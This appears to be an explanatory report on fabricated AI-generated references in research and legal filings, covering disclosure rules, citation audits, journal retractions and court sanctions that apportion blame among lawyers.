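Canada's Federal Court has published a count of the AI declarations it receives. On 20 December 2023 it told parties to declare "if they have used AI to create or generate new content", as Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* reports. Its May 2024 notice narrowed that duty and added a promise that a declaration would not, by itself, count against anyone.

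By 1 November 2024, Canada's Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 new cases. Judges then explained the rule in two YouTube videos. Justice Alan Diner's English video had a little over 400 views when Schmitz (2024) wrote *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Diner said that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that the cases exist. Lawyers could easily have thought otherwise, because the notice exempts AI that only gives recommendations on a person's own draft.

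Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared AI use, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. He suggested that people might not be using AI, might not know about the rule, or might be deliberately ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe, because if just one filing in a hundred contained AI-written passages, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

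The court's first penalty of this kind was the $100 order of June 2025. The immigration lawyer had taken the nonexistent cases from an AI tool called Visto.ai without checking them, and he admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. Associate Judge Catharine Moore first wrote that this "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court", as quoted in Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. But when she set the penalty, she took into account that he had apologised and had not charged his client. The government's lawyers, who stood to receive the money, had ignored all four directions and never told the judge about the false cases.

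In the Federal Court of Canada's decision, Moore wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", not the use of AI. A declaration would only have warned the other side, and Diner had said he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. In this case the opposing lawyers either did not look up the citations or looked them up and said nothing, so a warning probably would not have helped much.

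A few weeks later another judge struck a self-represented man's motion record from the file because it relied partly on a decision invented by AI, and ordered him to pay his opponent $500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*). In both cases the false citations led to the penalty. In October 2025, nearly two years after the first notice, Crampton told Schmitz that it was "disconcerting" how few lawyers were declaring AI use.

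Lawyers have little reason to comply, because the court's promise removes one drawback of declaring but adds no benefit. Lawyers who suspect that their citations are false have the most to gain from declaring, but they would gain more by checking the citations.

### Students and employees

Some universities require students to say whether they used AI. Chahna Gonsalves's *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (2024) reports that up to 74% of students at King's Business School in London failed to declare their use, although declarations were mandatory. In surveys and interviews, students said that they feared academic penalties, found the guidelines ambiguous, saw inconsistent enforcement and were influenced by what their classmates did. The figure comes from one school and depends on what students were willing to admit, so it may not hold for universities in general.

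Students have a stronger reason than authors not to disclose AI use, because the person who reads the declaration also marks the work. A student who used AI in a way the course forbids would have to admit to breaking the rules. If the use was allowed, the student may still worry that a marker will give less credit for it. A university could reduce that worry by having someone other than the marker read the declarations, or by releasing them only after marking, much as Hosseini and colleagues propose for journals.

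Students also use AI so widely that a marker may learn very little from a declaration. In a 2025 survey for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work. Many had used it to explain concepts or summarise articles, which only some declaration forms would cover.

Researchers studying workplaces have mostly asked employees whether they hide their use of AI. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. In another 2025 survey, by the software company Ivanti, roughly a third of office workers who used generative AI said they kept it secret from their employer, most often because they liked having a secret advantage.

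These surveys do not show how many people break disclosure rules, because many employers have none. Someone who doesn't mention that ChatGPT drafted an email is hiding it only in a weak sense. The wording of the question also matters. It is much easier to admit to ever having presented AI text as your own than to keeping your AI use secret from your employer. Both sponsors also sell services to companies worried about how their staff use technology.

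Secrecy about AI use makes it harder for colleagues to catch errors. Suppose the consulting firm had no official drafting tool and the analyst had quietly used a personal chatbot account. The supervisor would have assumed that the analyst found each trial by searching, and so would have had even less reason to ask for the source of the 12% figure. A firm that wants staff to report AI use has to make reporting safe, which is difficult if colleagues think AI users are lazy or managers respond to faster work by shortening the next deadline.

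### Does disclosure reduce errors?

Perlis made the best argument that disclosure rules might change what people do when he told MedPage Today that disclosing AI use makes authors "at least momentarily consider" that they are responsible for the whole article. But his team only counted how many authors declared AI use, and the other studies of journals and conferences measured use, honesty or the content of the disclosures. None of these studies compared the number of errors in papers with and without a disclosure.

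In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes at work. The survey also found widespread secrecy about AI use, but that doesn't show that secrecy caused the mistakes. People who use AI heavily have more chances both to hide their use and to be misled by it.

Agents4Science required all authors to estimate AI's contribution to their papers, but 56% of the papers had at least one reference that the organisers' software could not find. Although these papers are a poor guide to ordinary journals, they show that people can describe their use of AI in detail without checking what it produced.

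Disclosure statements also rarely mention the uses that create fabricated references. Among the 1,431 BMJ Group manuscripts that disclosed AI use, 87% mentioned improving the writing. Eight mentioned managing references according to the conference abstract, or 14 according to a preprint of the study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*. By either figure, fewer than one submission in 1,700 disclosed this use, so an editor who checked only those bibliographies would check almost none.

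A comparison of papers with and without a disclosure statement would be hard to interpret. Conscientious authors may be more likely both to disclose and to check their work, which would make disclosure look effective even if it did nothing. Heavy users of AI may also be more likely to disclose, which would make disclosure look harmful. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by counting fabricated references in the nearly 800 journals that began to require disclosure in 2025, before and after the change, and comparing the trend with that in journals whose rules stayed the same.

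Such a study would have enough papers to detect an effect. The journals in He and Bu's sample publish about 230 papers a year each, so 800 of them publish roughly 180,000 a year. At the rate CIDRAP reported for biomedicine in early 2026, one paper in 277, about 660 of those would contain a fabricated reference. If the new rules prevented even a quarter of these cases, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. It would also be worth having some journals ask authors to name who looked up the references, while others ask only whether the authors used AI.

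## Are fabricated references caught and papers retracted?

Fabricated references are the easiest errors for a signer to find, so the number that are published gives a rough idea of how often nobody checked. In April and May 2026, three teams published counts for the scientific literature. One found 4,046 fabricated references in about three years of biomedical papers. Another estimated that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone, and the third estimated that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain at least one.

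### Why the counts differ

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues produced the smallest count, published as a letter in *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, dating from January 2023 to February 2026. Most references in the archive carry a PubMed identifier, a number that links to one record in the main biomedical database. According to CIDRAP, the team's software compared the record behind each number with the details in the citing paper. If they differed by more than a harmless discrepancy, the software searched for the cited work in four databases, including Google Scholar. The team classed works found in none of them as fabricated.

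The 4,046 fabricated references were among 97.1 million that the team checked, or about one in 24,000, but the rate rose steeply over time. In 2023 only one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and early 2026, for which the team had seven weeks of papers, brought it to one in 277. By then there were 56.9 fabricated references for every 10,000 papers. Papers in the audit had about 39 checked references each, so roughly one reference in 6,900 was fabricated.

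Yin's team got a far larger total from a similar number of papers. They looked up 111 million references by title, taken from papers on PubMed Central and on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law), which host papers that haven't been peer reviewed. They found 95.1% of the references in two large databases. They then used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works, repaired titles that software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

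Some real works still had no match, as was the case before ChatGPT existed, so the team counted only the rise above the earlier rate. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The figure of 146,932 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

Both audits include PubMed Central, so we can compare them there. Yin's team estimated that one reference in 370 was fabricated, while the *Lancet* figures for the end of 2025 imply about one in 7,700, some twenty times lower. The most likely reason is how Topaz and colleagues chose their references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that they excluded references without a PubMed identifier, more than a fifth of the total. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its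 own, so the audit could find a fake only if someone had attached one anyway, and most fakes probably had none. Topaz's team checked how many of its flags were correct (91%), but not how many fakes it missed.

The larger estimate may be too high because it assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old rate. If authors began to cite more obscure or very recent works, the method would count some of them as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) shows how badly such audits can go wrong. Its first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. The researchers then re-audited the papers and corrected the record, because software that extracts references from PDFs can lose a space and break a genuine identifier, or mistake a piece of a table for a reference. Yin's team had to read PDFs for about 40% of the arXiv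 papers, but such errors would inflate its estimate only if they had become more common since 2022.

The method also undercounts fabricated references, because the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. A fake therefore passes once enough authors have copied it from one another's bibliographies.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes the third audit, by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. They randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and the journalists couldn't tell for the other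 13. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain at least one such reference.

This is the most reliable evidence that the *Lancet* count is too low, because people confirmed each case. The 1.6% rate is about seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year, even though the journalists checked only 100 publications and the software had flagged a few hundred more. The rate also fits the larger audit, in which the share of PubMed Central papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points.

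| Audit | Result | What it would miss | What it might wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* letter | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Fakes without a PubMed identifier | About 9% of the references it flagged |
| Yin | 146,932 references in 2025 | Fakes that several papers have already copied | Real works that databases cover poorly, if authors now cite more of them |
| Naddaf and Quill | 65 of about 4,000 publications | Fakes outside the 100 most suspicious publications | Very little, after checks by hand |

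None of the audits proves that AI wrote a particular reference. Paper mills and dishonest authors made up references before 2022. But the steepest rise in made-up references began in 2024, and Yin's team found more nonexistent references in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI. At three computer science conferences, the share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, according to a count of nearly 18,000 papers that Naddaf and Quill cite.

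### How many fakes do journals stop?

Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests publishers remove most of them. But Yin's team tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

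Both can be true. Yin's team could follow only preprints that a journal had accepted, so their sample excluded manuscripts that editors rejected because of their references. Shockman's comparison includes those manuscripts, along with many that editors rejected for other reasons. Journals therefore seem to stop many fabricated references by rejecting the papers that contain them, but seldom remove one from a paper they want to publish. Shockman has a commercial interest because he sells a remedy, although his figure is less alarming than that interest might suggest.

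arXiv shows the same pattern. Yin's team had access to 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected, and in August 2025 their rate of nonexistent references was 4.5 times that of accepted ones. The moderators were not checking bibliographies, but poor papers tend to have poor references too. Even so, 78.8% of the nonexistent references got through. These figures predate arXiv's one-year ban.

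A journal's prestige is only a partial guide to whether its references exist. Yin's team found the fewest nonexistent references in the tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact and the most in the lowest tenth, but no consistent pattern in between.

### What happens after publication

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had received no correction, so about 45 had received one (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026).

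The figure shows that journals rarely found these errors on their own, but not that they refuse to act when told. Many of the papers were only months old, and the audit was probably the first notice most editors had. Corrections are slow even when someone complains. PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, lists 20,784 papers that had comments before journals retracted them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. The median gap between the first comment and the retraction was 10 months, not counting papers that journals never retracted.

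The delay matters because people use the fabricated references in the meantime. Topaz's team could check 30 of the references in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery and found that 18 were fabricated, with real urologists named in them. Topaz told ThePrint that other papers already cite some of these references, and that they appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. A doctor reading such a review has no reason to check the sources cited by the papers it covers.

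Nobody has a good count of retractions for fabricated references. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, attributes 23% of the retractions in 2025 to citation violations, but most of these involved citation manipulation, and only some involved works that did not exist. Topaz and colleagues want research integrity databases to list fabricated references as a separate category.

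### Correction or retraction?

Most journals follow COPE's guidelines on retraction. In the older version, COPE (2020) told editors to consider retracting a paper if they had clear evidence that its findings were unreliable, whether through honest error or fabrication. Under that test, the editor has to decide whether the findings are still reliable without the fake reference. If a chemist measures the melting point of a compound and cites one nonexistent paper in the introduction, the measurement is unaffected and a correction is enough. If a literature review concludes that a treatment works and half its studies don't exist, a correction can't make that conclusion reliable.

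COPE updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes two additions that affect AI-assisted work. Editors should now retract papers for "any form of misrepresentation", which includes "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence". They should also retract when there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research.

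Under the first addition, editors could retract a paper for undisclosed AI use. Under the older test, the wildlife disease article whose reference list ChatGPT spoiled would have needed only a correction, because the original list was sound and the argument did not depend on the change. Under the new wording, an editor could retract it. Read literally, the wording also covers an accurate paper whose author used a chatbot to polish the English without disclosing it. Editors are unlikely to go that far, if only because they would have to retract a large share of recent papers.

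COPE recommends an expression of concern, which warns readers while the journal investigates, for cases that will take several months to resolve. It sets no deadline for retraction but tells editors to retract "as soon as possible" once they are convinced, without waiting for the authors to cooperate or for a university to finish investigating. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that journals should publish the retraction notice within a few weeks of the decision, and that it can now take many months.

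Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that the company corrects a paper if the authors can document what went wrong, such as a translation tool altering the references, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he said, fake references reflect wider problems. Hosseini thinks authors should be free not to disclose AI help with their prose, but he believes a journal must publish a correction even when a fake reference doesn't affect the findings.

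### An article on whistleblowing

In April 2025 the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal, published an article on whistleblowing by people with disabilities in Ethiopian public education. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, came across it while looking into a whistleblowing case and couldn't find some of the works it cited. She then looked up all 29 references and concluded that at least 19 were fabricated (Retraction Watch, 2025). Eleven of those cited the *Journal of Business Ethics*, another Springer Nature journal, so the publisher could have caught them by searching its own website.

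The corresponding author told Retraction Watch that the authors had used ChatGPT to generate the references, but that "the research is real and used real data". That may be true, and under COPE's older test it would be a reason to keep the findings and correct the list. But an article that uses earlier research to interpret interviews or survey answers loses much of its meaning when two-thirds of that research doesn't exist. On 2 December 2025 the publisher was still investigating. Retraction Watch later dated the retraction to 2025, so it came within a month of the news report and about eight months after publication.

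### Two retractions at a medical ethics journal

The *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which BMJ Group publishes, retracted two papers within a few weeks in 2026. A high-school student in Massachusetts was the sole author of the first, on bias in the pharmaceutical industry's use of AI. The journal published it in September 2025 and retracted it on 28 May 2026. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the journal wrote in its retraction notice that the author had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" without verifying them, and that several of the sources did not exist. The journal also cited evidence of peer-review manipulation, so we can't tell whether the references alone would have led the journal to retract the paper. The student agreed to the retraction.

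The second paper was about the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows doping. Arandjelović's *Against moral panic and citation fiction*, published in another journal, *Bioethics*, criticised the paper and called for editors to check references before publication. The Enhanced Games paper's author told the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that they had written the text themselves and used AI only to understand the sources. That explanation is incomplete, because asking a chatbot to explain a paper you already have does not add a nonexistent paper to your reference list.

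The journal retracted the article because the references supporting its argument did not exist and because they resulted from "undeclared AI use with inadequate oversight by the author", which the journal treats as misrepresentation (*Retraction*, 2026). It also promised to inform the author's organisation.

The student's paper appeared well over a year after BMJ Group made its question about AI use mandatory. The question did not keep the fabricated references out. In the Enhanced Games case, the missing declaration became an additional charge against the author after someone else found the fakes. This is what we would expect if disclosure mainly assigned blame, but two cases can't show how many authors the question prompted to check their references.

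### An editorial by the journal's own editors

In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece on academic freedom by its two editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of its 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. One scholar was credited with an article in a journal to which he had never submitted anything. The editorial also paraphrased a real article but cited a fake one, so the reference could not lead readers to the real source.

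The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors to help verify the references. On 12 November it retracted the piece because their responses had not resolved its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. It was enough that the authors had signed the piece and couldn't account for its sources. The publisher did not have to prove that AI was involved, which fake references only suggest.

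### Papers that journals kept

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that the *International Dental Journal* had cited a work of his that he didn't recognise. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it gave the journal as *Nature* and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. He reported it on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected the reference in March. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify possible references, that the authors had verified them all, and that this one slipped in during drafting without affecting the conclusions. A correction seems right for a single bad reference to a work that does exist in another form.

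Other corrections are harder to reconcile with the retractions. One publisher planned to correct several papers by a sports journal's editor-in-chief, although a commenter had counted 16 nonexistent sources in one, a study of soccer players' ages. One could defend this because the players' ages don't depend on the bibliography, whereas an opinion piece has little except its sources. But the whistleblowing authors could have defended their data the same way.

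Disclosing AI use did not prevent errors in a paper criticising PubPeer that *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published on 13 November 2025. Its authors acknowledged using AI for "partial language editing", but five of its 17 references did not exist, including one to an article attributed to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal's editor-in-chief, who was also the last author, told Retraction Watch that two colleagues had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes (*Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, 2025). If so, the authors tried to verify the references with a tool that can invent them, and their disclosure did not cover that use. The journal's AI-text detector had found nothing wrong. Six days after publication, the journal added a note warning readers that it had concerns.

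People outside the journal found the errors in most of these cases: a reader, a rival, and a scholar who received an alert about his own name. In another case, a librarian at an English hospital searched for two articles that a colleague needed and found that 12 of a paper's 14 references did not exist.

Readers who look up a few references mainly catch papers with many fakes. A reader who looks up three references at random from the whistleblowing article has a 97% chance of hitting a fabricated one. In a paper with one fake among 40 references, the chance is 7.5%. Of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references, 91% had only one or two. Most authors who fail to check their references will therefore probably never hear from such a reader, and the cases that make the news are the extreme ones.

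Even large clean-ups may be incomplete. Vainker, a critic who reported suspect papers to the British Educational Research Association, says the association privately intended to retract about 40 of them. He alleges in Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* that many more remain, including in three journals from which the association has retracted nothing.

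### Automatic checks at submission

Topaz thinks it unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference, and wants publishers to run automatic checks before peer review. These checks follow much the same steps as the audits:

1. Software splits the bibliography into separate references, and each reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifier.
2. It searches scholarly databases, and sometimes the web, for an exact match or the closest one.
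3. It compares the details. A misspelled name is a minor problem, while a title that belongs to no known work is a major one. Grounded AI's software treats a reference as especially suspicious if the work is missing from a journal that the databases cover.
4. A person follows the link, searches the web and looks in the archive of the cited journal.

The last step is necessary because simple matching raises many false alarms. Yin's first pass failed to match 4.9% of references, and nearly all of those were real works or badly extracted text. At that rate, an ordinary paper with 40 references would have about two flagged. Some publishers' records disagree with the databases, and some references are in styles the software can't read. Several of the papers that *Nature*'s journalists couldn't resolve cited regional journals in languages other than English.

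Even at a large conference, people can check flagged references quickly. GPTZero, a company that also sells an AI-text detector, screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference and flagged 9,000. At 40 seconds each, one person could look those up in 100 hours, an average of about 20 seconds for every submission to the conference. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every paper they found to contain a fabricated reference, but would not say how many there were.

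Several publishers now use such systems. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of these are false alarms. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, looks for odd partial matches in a plagiarism checker and then checks them by hand. She rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

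All five publishers in *Nature*'s sample said they check references, yet each had more than five publications with references that the journalists couldn't validate. When a submission contains a fake reference, Springer Nature withdraws the submission, Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject it or ask for a revision, and Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. Johnston bars the authors from resubmitting the work to her journal.

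### Would checks do more than disclosure?

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts and 16 contain a fabricated reference, the rate in *Nature*'s sample. At BMJ Group's rate, about 57 of the 1,000 would include a disclosure of AI use. Even if the 16 were five times as likely as the rest to include one, an editor who checked references only in manuscripts with a disclosure would catch four or five. Software that checked all 1,000 and missed a fifth of the fakes would catch about 13. That miss rate is a guess, because neither the companies nor the audits have published a good figure, but the software would have to miss more than two-thirds of the fakes to do as badly as the editor.

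ICLR used both disclosure statements and reference-checking software on the same papers. Nearly two-thirds of the submissions included a statement, and the software still found about 1,000 manuscripts with suspect references.

Checks may also change what authors do, because they make discovery likely. An author can reasonably expect never to be banned by arXiv, but can't expect to escape a check that a journal runs on every paper. Authors can first run similar software themselves, such as CheckIfExist, which is free for anyone, or bibCheck, which France's national research agency gives its scientists. If the journal merely asks for a new reference list when a paper fails, authors lose little by leaving the checking to the journal. Johnston's ban on resubmission gives them more reason to check first.

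Nobody has yet shown that authors respond in this way. The *Lancet* rate rose from 51.3 to 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers between the end of 2025 and early 2026, much more slowly than before, but seven weeks is too short to tell whether it has levelled off. Better models could also slow the rise. Publishers could settle the question by releasing monthly counts of confirmed fabricated references in submissions from before and after they announced their checks.

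These checks can't catch misdescribed sources, and they may lead to new ones. One journal editor, commenting on Retraction Watch's report about the whistleblowing article, described letting authors replace their fake references and receiving a new set that AI had also made up. A more capable tool would have supplied real papers, which the software would pass whether or not they supported the text. If the consulting firm had run such a check, the analyst might have asked the drafting tool to replace the invented trial and received a real one that measured patients' satisfaction with follow-up clinics. The new reference would have passed, and the 12% figure would have stayed in the report.

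## Whom courts punish for AI errors, and whether it deters

When a judge penalises someone over a fabricated reference, the judge usually explains why in a public order that covers everyone who signed the filing. These orders are the fullest record of how people in authority divide the blame for an AI error.

### The duty that existed before AI

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11. Anyone who signs a filing, submits it or later argues from it certifies that, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has made no reasonable inquiry and has broken the rule, even if they sincerely believed the case was real. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

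A signer can't delegate the duty. Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas traced this to a 1989 Supreme Court decision in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), and added that blindly relying on another lawyer can itself break the rule.

The penalty can go no further than needed to deter the lawyer from doing it again and others in the same position from doing the same. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the judge can make the lawyer pay that side's fees. Without such a request, the judge can impose a fine but can't award fees. Appeals courts disagree about how much fault the judge must find when no one has asked for sanctions. The court covering New York requires bad faith, and the one covering California ordinarily requires conduct close to contempt, but carelessness is enough in Pennsylvania and Kansas. So if only the judge notices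 an invented case, a careless but honest lawyer could owe a fine in Kansas and nothing in New York.

England has no single equivalent. Barristers and solicitors have a duty, set out in their regulators' codes of conduct, not to mislead the court. A judge can make lawyers pay costs that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has wasted. The High Court can also summon lawyers to explain themselves at a "Hamid hearing", named after a 2012 immigration case, and can then refer them to their regulator or start contempt proceedings.

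### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge, Kevin Castel, questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them.

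Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed the $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He faulted them for failing to check the cases and for choosing to "double down" when they could have corrected the record.

### Ayinde and the people who run law firms

In the leading English decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court heard two cases together. Ayinde was seeking emergency housing, and his written claim cited five cases that did not exist. An earlier judge had ordered his barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either invented the citations on purpose or used AI and given an untrue account of it. In the companion case, a claim for about £89 million against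 Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

The court held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt, but it did not start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and it was unclear how well she had been trained and supervised. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also told heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners of law firms to take practical and effective measures to prevent such misuse, and warned that it would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

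Rule 11 makes a firm responsible when one of its lawyers breaks the rule, whereas the English court proposed to ask what the leaders did beforehand. That question is more relevant to what went wrong at the consulting firm in the invented case.

### How judges divide the blame among signers

Five lawyers signed the brief at issue in *Lexos*, a patent case before Robinson. The one who drafted it had over 30 years' experience and practiced with only a paralegal. He asked ChatGPT twice for supporting cases, once by telling it to act as a judge and write the order he wanted. He put the results in the brief without checking them or telling anyone. An associate at another firm added exhibit numbers and corrected typos. Two senior lawyers at that firm, including the lead lawyer on the case, never read the brief. The fifth signer was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in Kansas who must sign alongside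 lawyers from other states. He read the brief but didn't look up any of the citations.

The judge found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 and set each penalty according to fault. The drafter owed $5,000, lost his permission to appear in her court and had to report himself to his licensing authorities. The two who had not read the brief owed $3,000 each, and local counsel owed $1,000. She publicly admonished the associate but did not fine him, because his superiors had neither told nor expected him to check the work of a far more experienced lawyer.

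The associate's firm had banned AI, and its senior lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect a lawyer elsewhere of using it. The ban did not convince Robinson that the same thing would not happen again, because it came without training, enforcement or a checking procedure and didn't bind outside lawyers. She cited the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on managers' duties and ordered the lead lawyer, who also ran the firm, to set up procedures for checking citations and file a description of them with the court.

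A week earlier, a federal judge in Philadelphia had ruled in a case where a junior did use AI. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, Kearney (2026) found eight defective citations in a motion that a New York lawyer and her local counsel had signed. A newly graduated law clerk at the New York firm had done the research with two of Lexis's AI tools. The supervisor had asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and accepted her assurance that she had. The firm dismissed the clerk after the errors came to light.

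Kearney ordered the supervisor to pay a $4,000 fine personally and wrote that dismissing the clerk instead of correcting the motion reflected "a misallocation of responsibility". On the day its opponent pointed out a false quotation in this case, the firm had also learned that the clerk was secretly using AI in two others. A week later, it filed another brief without rechecking the motion.

Robinson and Kearney both listed earlier penalties, and the table sets three of them beside their own.

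| Case | Person who used AI | Other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000, and removal from the case | $1,000 each for two who signed without reviewing the filing |
| *Mattox*, Oklahoma, 2025 | $3,000 | $1,000 for one who signed without reviewing; $2,000 for one who did not sign |
| *N.Z. v. Fenix*, California, 2025 | $3,000 | $10,000 for co-counsel who signed |
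| *Lifetime Well*, Pennsylvania, 2026 | No court penalty, but the firm dismissed her | $4,000 for the supervisor; local counsel had to circulate the ruling to other lawyers |
| *Lexos*, Kansas, 2026 | $5,000, and loss of permission to appear | $3,000 each for two who had not read the brief; $1,000 for local counsel; nothing for the associate |

The person who used AI usually pays the most, and people who signed without reading pay a third to three-fifths as much. In *Fenix*, the firm that signed paid more than the person who used AI, because it normally proofread other firms' contributions and had skipped that step for a trusted colleague.

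These judges have mostly avoided the outcome Elish warned of, in which the most junior person takes the blame, but they can do so only because the seniors signed. The consulting firm's supervisor signed nothing, so a judge applying the same approach would start with the junior analyst and the co-author. Kearney's order also did not restore the clerk's job, which was probably worth far more to her than $4,000.

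Judges treat local counsel inconsistently. The one in Philadelphia admitted signing without reading the cited cases and paid nothing, while the one in Kansas, who had noticed and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, paid $1,000. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing local counsel was generous, since a lawyer who gets a brief too late to check it can refuse to sign.

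### When the lawyer denies using AI

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a murder appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but she said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Without trying to settle whether AI was involved, the court struck the citations and the arguments that depended on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify authorities whether or not AI produced them (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #22*, 2026).

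This spares courts the kind of questioning that preceded Canada's $100 order. In Nebraska, the lawyer's denial did not affect whether she had broken her duty.

Courts also punish people for misdescribing sources, an error that arXiv's ban seldom reaches. Of the eleven problems in the *Lexos* brief, only one was a case that did not exist, and one was a case with the wrong citation. The other nine involved real decisions that did not contain the quotation or support the claim. The opponent's lawyers found these errors because they had to read the cases to answer the brief.

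### When the firm or the client pays

Courts vary even more in how much they punish firms than in how much they punish individual lawyers. Late in 2025, a court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500 towards the other side's fees, over a brief that misrepresented the law in fourteen places, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at one of the state's best-known firms $2,500 and decided not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

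After a federal prosecutor in North Carolina filed a brief with invented quotations, a magistrate judge ordered the leaders of the prosecutor's office to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026).

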